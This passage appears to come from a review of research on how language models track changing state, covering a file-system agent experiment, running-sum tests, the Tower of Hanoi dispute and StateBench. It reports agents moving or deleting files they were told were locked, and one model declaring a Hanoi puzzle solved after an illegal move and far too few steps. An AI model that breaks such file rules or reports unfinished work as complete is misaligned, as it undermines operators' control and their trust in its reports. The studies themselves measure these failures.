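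Mouseli and Moayedi used two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both can either reason before giving a command or give it directly, so the two modes can be compared without changing the weights. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt. One setting kept only the commands, another added the short replies around them, and a third added the full reasoning. All three kept the system's messages.

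They measured the violation rate, which is the number of attempts to move or delete a locked file divided by all attempts that would have succeeded if the file had been unlocked.

| Reasons before acting? | Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
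| Yes | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of generating reasoning, because neither condition keeps reasoning from earlier turns. For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowers the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. The difference between the second and fourth rows is the effect of retaining reasoning, which is 0.5 points and could be zero. For Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of generating reasoning is 10.4 points and the effect of retaining it is 1.4 points. Generating reasoning also reduced violations in every other Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

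Retaining the chain of thought mattered more when there was more to track. In the sixteen-turn version, with seven toggles instead of three, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the replies didn't help.

Retention had other benefits that the violation rate doesn't measure. The share of episodes in which Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task without a violation rose from 53% to 65%, mainly because the agent locked the report more often. Qwen3-8B's new reasoning also fell from about 8,300 characters per turn to 3,600. The model seems to have needed less new reasoning because it could read its earlier reasoning, though it also had a longer prompt to process.

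Notes helped most when the agent could not reason. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions per model from completed episodes and asked for the next command directly, with and without the earlier text. Keeping all the earlier text cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of this reduction came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files with notes and no current reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned without notes.

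### Notes that have gone out of date

Suppose the agent has correctly written "beta.log is unlocked". The system then announces that the background job has toggled beta.log, so the file is now locked and the note is wrong. To see whether the agent adjusts, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 150 such points per model and asked for the next command with and without the announcement. The toggle locked the file in half of the cases and unlocked it in the other half.

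They summarize the result as update sensitivity, which counts every change in the direction of the new lock:

update sensitivity = (drop in moves after locking + rise in moves after unlocking) / 150

The score is 1 if the announcement always changes the decision in the right direction and 0 if it makes no difference overall. The table shows how often the agent moved the file, out of 75 cases in each direction, when the earlier replies stayed in the prompt.

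| Model | Reasons before acting? | Toggle locks the file: moves without → with it | Toggle unlocks the file: moves without → with it | Update sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 → 1 | 0 → 8 | 0.31 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly acted as if its note were still true. The outdated note led to more errors, with the model moving the newly locked file 31 times when its earlier replies were in the prompt and 10 times when they were not.

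With reasoning, the same notes became useful, raising Qwen3-8B's update sensitivity by 0.14 even though every note was wrong by the time the model had to act. This makes sense if the model uses a note as a starting point, since reading "unlocked" and applying one toggle gives the right answer with little work.

Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the job had toggled the same file earlier in the episode. In eleven of the traces, the model wrote that the job had toggled the file "again" but concluded that it was unlocked. Since each note already reflected the earlier toggle, the model appears to have gone back over the history and confused the two events.

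Mouseli and Moayedi tested this explanation by labeling each announcement with the command it followed and adding a sentence saying that different announcements were different events. In a fresh run, these changes cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 and raised its correct moves of newly unlocked files from 16 to 26. They had no clear effect when Qwen3-8B didn't reason, and little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. So part of the difficulty was telling the updates apart, which a list of numbered swaps would avoid.

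### Which text produces the benefit

Reasoning gives the model extra tokens as well as content. To separate their effects, Mouseli and Moayedi placed different texts before the command in 400 saved prompts per model.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the model's reasoning had tokens | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
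| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and folder | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

Dots didn't clearly help, just as they hadn't in Lanham and colleagues' test. Reasoning from a different episode, which was fluent and on topic but described the wrong locks, didn't lower the violation rate either. Traces from other mazes had worked well in the maze experiments, but those models had trained on irrelevant traces from the start.

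The most surprising result came from the accurate table, which gave Qwen3-8B the whole current state, yet the model violated the rule more often in total than it did with no text. The table led it to check a file in 18 cases instead of 155 and to issue a move in 148 instead of 79, often for a file that the table listed as locked. In the cups task, the last state is the answer. Here the model also has to combine the state with the rule and choose a command, and its own reasoning contains that choice.

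Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped reasoning traces between paired histories that differed only in whether one log file was initially locked. The file's lock status never changed afterward. Given the reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with 45 when the file was actually unlocked. With its own reasoning for the locked version, it never moved the file. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way, moving the file in 41 of 104 pairs in either history when given the unlocked version's reasoning. The commands therefore followed the supplied reasoning almost regardless of the history, although the history was still in the prompt.

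Changing individual statements had much less effect than swapping the whole trace. When the researchers reversed the explicit statements about the file's lock and kept the rest of the reasoning, the model changed whether it moved the file in only one pair. One edited trace listed alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)", and the model left the file alone. The command seems to depend more on the plan in the trace than on the written state. The state may still have mattered, because the model had already used it to make the plan before the edit.

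The swap gave different results when the background job had toggled the file's lock once. The lock was then in the opposite of its initial state, so the model had to work out the current state. The table counts the pairs in which the model moved the file.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B (122 pairs): file now locked | Qwen3-8B: file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B (303 pairs): file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B: file now unlocked |
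|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| The model's own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Qwen3-8B again did what the supplied reasoning implied, even when that meant moving a locked file. Swapping the traces made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in only 12 of the 303 pairs when the file was unlocked and 7 when it was locked, so a swap could change little, and the two counts traded places. This suggests that Qwen3.5-9B's traces barely distinguished the two versions, not that the model ignored them.

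Asking the model about a lock, or probing its internal values, predicted its actions poorly. Mouseli and Moayedi score such readouts by how often a locked file ranks above an unlocked one, so 0.5 is chance. Qwen3-8B's answers without reasoning scored 0.99 when no toggle had occurred since the last explicit value, but 0.28 after an odd number of toggles, which means that they favored the old value. The model's own reasoning raised the second score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of toggles, with or without reasoning. Probes trained on Qwen3-8B's internal values also became much less accurate after toggles. Activation patching showed that the answer about the lock depended mostly on the words of the question in the middle layers, while the command depended more on the earlier history.

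### How far "computation, not memory" holds

The title *Computation, Not Memory* refers to what happens between turns, so reasoning within a turn may still rely on memory. In the test with different texts, Qwen3-8B's reasoning had a median length of 1,717 tokens, enough to write down a lock, apply a toggle and write down the new lock many times. Those written locks would be states of the same kind as the rows of cups. Deleting the trace after the command removes them from later turns, but the model has already used them. Mouseli and Moayedi didn't edit a trace partway through and let the model continue, so their experiments don't show how much each step depended on the last written state.

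The experiments also kept every message in the prompt, which favored fresh computation over notes because an agent without notes could always start again from the initial locks and apply the toggles. If the system deleted the first message and kept only the announcements, the agent couldn't work out the state of a lock that it hadn't since checked, set or written down. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that notes may matter more in such cases.

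Most of the 20.9-point gain may not come from tracking changes. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the file's last explicit value was "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the model had failed to apply a rule to a fact in its prompt. The gain is therefore a poor estimate of how much reasoning helps with state tracking. The experiment with outdated notes is more direct evidence of that.

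The format of the history also affected the results. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the history as plain text instead of a chat, the violation rate was 27.1% without reasoning, 17.7% with reasoning, and 7.6% when earlier reasoning also stayed in the prompt. Keeping earlier reasoning thus appeared to help about as much as generating new reasoning. But when the prompt showed only past commands, the model mostly stopped reasoning and imitated them, so keeping earlier reasoning helped here partly because the model continued to reason. In the chat version, the researchers inserted the earlier reasoning as ordinary text, which may differ from the format the models were trained on.

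Both models are small and come from the same developer. The comparison between generating and not generating also doesn't control for computation, although the results with dots suggest that extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit.

Other agents depend more on their stored records. *StateWise* (2026) tests agents with stored memory by changing a single record while keeping the task, the workspace and all other records the same. Corrupting that record lowered the agent's outcome score from 80.7% to 38.7% over 150 cases.

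Studies of retained reasoning in larger or more varied tasks have found mixed results. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved reasoning models by about 2% to 5% on a multi-turn test of tool use. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, reports consistent gains, the largest in long searches and software engineering. These tasks require an agent to remember plans and findings, which it can't always reconstruct as easily as a lock. But in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), which tests conversations with goals such as persuading someone to donate, keeping Qwen3.8-Flash's earlier reasoning lowered three of the four average scores and raised the other.

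*Think or Remember* (2026) lists developers' different defaults for how much earlier reasoning a model keeps. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 kept only the reasoning from the current turn, while GPT-5.6 keeps reasoning from all earlier turns where the format allows. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 discards earlier reasoning, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 keep it. Qwen3.6 keeps only the reasoning produced since the user's latest message, but has a switch for keeping the rest.

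## How long a chain models can follow in practice

A model that writes down each state and uses what it wrote will still sometimes get one wrong. With reversible updates such as swaps, a single uncorrected error makes the final state wrong, so the length of chain a model can follow depends on how often it makes errors.

### From the accuracy of one step to the length of a chain

Suppose a model applies each swap correctly with probability p, regardless of what came before, and never repairs a mistake. It then gets two swaps right with probability p × p, and H swaps right with probability pᴴ. The horizon length for a success rate s is the H at which this probability equals s. Taking logarithms gives a formula for it:

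pᴴ = s

H · ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

A model would need an accuracy of about 99.9989% per step, or one error in 92,000 steps, to have an even chance of tracking all 64,000 updates correctly in the longest tasks mentioned so far.

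When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from this that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

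Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Accuracy may drop as the chain grows, as *h1* (2025) found for a model that solved 82.79% of single grade-school mathematics problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains and 56.75% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06% and 20.07%.

Models also sometimes repair their mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic. In *ReflectPO* (2026), another model judged runs in which Qwen3-8B used tools over several turns. Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any.

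### A running sum with nothing to plan

Long tasks usually require a model to decide what to do as well as to do it. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model doesn't have to decide what to do. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

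Each reply contains only the total, but it stays in the conversation, so it serves as a written state, like a row of cups. The next step needs only the latest total and the new word.

The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce the same result. Larger models went longer without an error, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although each family had at most four sizes.

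When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up a number and adding two numbers separately, the models stayed almost perfect over many turns. When the user supplied the number and the models only had to add it to a running total, accuracy slowly declined. The full task was harder still. The models seem to struggle to keep a total up to date while also searching the dictionary.

### Errors that lead to more errors

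One early mistake can make every later total wrong, even if the model isn't getting worse. Sinha and colleagues therefore also used a measure that counted a reply as correct if it followed from the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Accuracy fell as the runs went on by this measure too.

Accuracy could fall over a long conversation because of the conversation's length or the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length alone reduces it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals, another wrong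 total may be a likely continuation.

Larger models handled longer chains better, but their size did not prevent self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they got worse as the history contained more errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply did not self-condition, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to solve the task. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to the old totals, so they presumably had to work out the sum again from the words. If so, they avoided the harm of wrong totals by not relying on them, much like the file-system agents that could recompute a lock from the messages.

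Writing out steps doesn't by itself protect a model from self-conditioning. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps still self-conditioned when the researchers filled the history with generated traces containing errors. Telling the models to check the previous total first helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the checks soon used up the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors in their checks.

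Keeping only the most recent turns worked better, and keeping fewer turns led to a larger improvement. This would not work for an agent that still needs a fact from its first turn.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in existing records of agent failures. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, resembled it, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They estimated these figures by reading annotations by hand, and it is often debatable which step in a run was the first mistake.

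### Thousands of additions in one turn

Sinha and colleagues used the same task to test how models handle a long list given all at once. They put the words in a single message, asked only for the final total, and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

Without written steps, none of the tested models managed more than six additions, including Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters. In the related multi-turn experiments, Qwen3-8B sometimes put its working inside the answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90", even though it was instructed not to. With written steps, the models released by mid-2025 did far better. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the horizon formula to the measured lengths.

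| Model | Additions at 80% success | Implied errors per addition | Implied length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 6,760 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 1,340 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 | 1,190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 370 |

The measured lengths are rough because each of these models attempted only 20 to 50 lists. The implied figures also assume a constant error rate, which the multi-turn experiments contradict.

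GPT-5's score may reflect the token limit as much as its accuracy. Reasoning models could write up to 32,000 tokens, or about 15 for each of 2,176 additions. That is enough to note a word's value and the new total, but a model that wrote 20 tokens per addition would have run out after 1,600 additions. However, Sinha and colleagues report that they made sure the limits were sufficient.

Extra computation helped less when it ran in parallel than when it went into a written chain. A Gemma 3 model answered many times without written steps, using as many tokens in total as a written chain, and its most common answer was taken as final. This improved accuracy only slightly. Each attempt starts over, so a model that can't reach the right total in one pass has no earlier result to build on.

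However, adding up a list is in TC0, so a transformer could in theory give the total for a list of any length in a direct answer. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that future models might learn to do this, and the test would then no longer measure sequential work. This caveat doesn't apply to the multi-turn version, where the model receives one word at a time and has to reply before it sees the next.

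They therefore added a version in which each word stands for a 2 × 2 matrix and the model has to multiply the matrices in order. Researchers generally believe that computing long products of such matrices lies outside TC0. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written steps, but could multiply many more with them. The failure at two matrices is weak evidence about depth, because multiplying two such matrices already takes eight multiplications and four additions.

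Qwen3-Next, which combines Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention, outperformed larger models that use only ordinary attention. This result is consistent with the case for carrying state inside the network.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

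The puzzle involves choosing moves and tracking state, since a move is legal only if the disks are where the model believes they are. The required answer lists moves such as "disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2", so it records changes but never the full state.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to zero. Near that point, the models also began to reason less as the puzzles got larger, although most runs were far below the token limit. Adding a correct algorithm to the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

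Part of this collapse follows from how fast the puzzle grows. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success if accuracy per move is constant. The table shows the chance of success under that assumption.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
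| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that got 99% of its moves right would appear to fail abruptly between six and nine disks, even if later moves were no harder for it than the first. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten. It also doesn't explain why models' accuracy collapsed in Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two groups of counters, on a version that takes only 24 moves to solve.

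Lawsen (2025) argued in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiment had measured limits on output. A draft assumed that models would repeat the growing list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at about seven disks. Lawsen corrected the estimate after readers pointed out that models usually write the list only once. At ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, so the token limit can't explain a collapse at eight.

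Lawsen also suggested that models often fail because they choose not to write out a long solution. In one replication, a model broke off, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. The test had too few trials for firm conclusions, and it shows only that the models knew the method, since the computer running the program would keep track of the disks.

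Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the first illegal move came well before any limit. With eight disks, it came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks, usually within the first 100 of 1,023. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 without random token choice, in case an unlucky choice in a long answer was causing the failures. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with random choice.

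Two further experiments make output limits an unlikely explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles of up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still struggled with puzzles of about eight disks or more.

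This second experiment doesn't isolate execution either. Someone who receives a half-solved tower has to work out which part of the plan comes next, which a person solving it from the start would already know. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they had trouble with as few as four disks. In most trials they tracked the disks well enough to avoid illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

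In River Crossing, another of the original puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the study had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes many easy, repetitive crossings. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is short but allows few mistakes.

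Sinha and colleagues accept the puzzle results but not the conclusion. They argue that the models knew the plan but failed to execute it, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. The experiment that supplied the algorithm supports this reading, since supplying it would easily have fixed a missing plan. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes failures on such puzzles to errors in executing simple steps, and finds that models need to split up the work to remain stable over long runs. Whether unreliable execution counts as a failure of reasoning is partly a matter of definition, but it is a failure of state tracking either way.

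### Four causes of failure

The Hanoi dispute lasted so long partly because a final score of zero can have several causes. They leave different signs in the trace.

| Cause | Sign in the trace | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong step | A state that doesn't follow from the last state and the right update | Replay the trace, or correct the state and let the model continue |
| A lost place | A step that uses the wrong update, or a skipped or repeated stretch | Number the updates, or supply them one at a time |
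| An exhausted budget | Text that ends at the token limit | Raise the limit and run the task again |
| A choice not to write every step | Text that ends early or summarizes steps, with tokens to spare | Ask for a fixed number of steps at a time |

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B's attempt at a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a reasoning phase. The first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 the model tried to put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It then wrote 40 more moves and stated at move 63 that every disk had reached the target peg, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

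In the MD5 experiment in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to carry four large numbers through 64 rounds and 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, so the model only had to pass on the right numbers in the right order. It still got steps wrong and lost its place. Its most common original error was rearranging the four numbers incorrectly at the end of a round.

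Seven long runs instead jumped from round 39 to round 48, which no successful run did. This skips eight rounds of three calls each, so a run with this gap has 172 calls instead of 196. The paper gives a run of exactly 172 calls as an example of stopping early, but the number of calls alone may not show whether a model chose to stop or lost its place.

On one provider's servers, the model returned the correct result in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. Another 71 runs there produced no result, in some cases because the developers aborted them. Counting these as failures would reduce the success rate to 20%. In long tasks, enough runs loop or stop that excluding them can greatly change the estimate.

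Success here depended on the model's reasoning from earlier turns, unlike in the file-system experiments, and it collapsed when the researchers removed that reasoning. It also collapsed when they moved the same text from the reasoning channel to the visible reply, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The information was still in the context, so the model's training on a particular format must matter too. The experiment comes from a small company and used one family of model weights, so other models may be less sensitive to the format.

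A token budget can run out quickly, since a model that tracks 4,000 updates and writes 15 tokens for each needs 60,000 tokens. Skipping some states saves tokens but makes each remaining step harder, so the model may get one wrong.

### StateBench and the models of September 2026

The latest measurements come from StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026, on tasks from each of the four difficulty levels. The models had to give the final value of every variable.

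All four models did well when a program wrote each variable once or overwrote it with fixed values. When the program incremented variables or swapped their values, accuracy fell to chance (close to zero in this format) on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. For the swap tasks, that is very roughly 400 to 4,400 updates, judging by the benchmark's typical and longest prompts.

The tasks at the different levels use the same number of variables and put the assignments in the same places, so length alone can't explain the gap. The levels differ in how many earlier assignments a final value depends on. In the easy tasks, each final value appears in the prompt and the model only has to find the right assignment, so high scores show only that these models can search a long text. In the hard tasks, a value can depend on a chain of earlier assignments, up to about 21,000 of them in the self-increment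 tasks and 32,000 in the swap tasks.

The failures are harder to interpret, and they are not evidence that written states stop working at these lengths. The paper calls the four systems reasoning models but does not give their reasoning settings, output limits or available tools in its main text or appendices. The models may have made an error while writing out thousands of states, run out of tokens, skipped steps or answered directly. With a tool for running code, they could have computed the answer by executing the assignments.

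The models probably wrote something down on the shorter inputs. Sinha and colleagues found that large models from 2025 could chain at most six additions in a direct answer. In StateBench, two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters had to choose among five possible final states, and they performed at chance on swap tasks of every length. One of them combined Gated DeltaNet with attention, an architecture that can represent the solution, so having such an architecture wasn't enough. But the four newer models are much more capable in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

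Smaller recurrent models trained on the benchmark itself can track thousands of updates without written steps. After training on 8 to 256 updates, Gated DeltaNet models with 275 million parameters were still perfectly accurate at 64,000 updates on the first three levels. On swap tasks, the models with the wider range of β stayed accurate to about ten times the training length. Transformers of the same size did not fully learn the swap tasks even at their training lengths.

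Wording may also account for some failures. StateBench presents the same updates in six ways, including as code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms. Small pretrained models were almost perfect on write-once tasks in one format and close to chance in another. Since the underlying updates are identical, the difference must come from reading them or finding the relevant ones, not from applying them.

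The frontier models could have scored near zero on the longest inputs even if they wrote every state and each step was very reliable. A model with 99.9% accuracy per update has a 67% chance of completing 400 updates without error, but only a 1.2% chance of completing 4,400. To test the written states, researchers would need to run the benchmark with reasoning on, no code execution and a known budget large enough for every update, then find the first wrong state in each trace.
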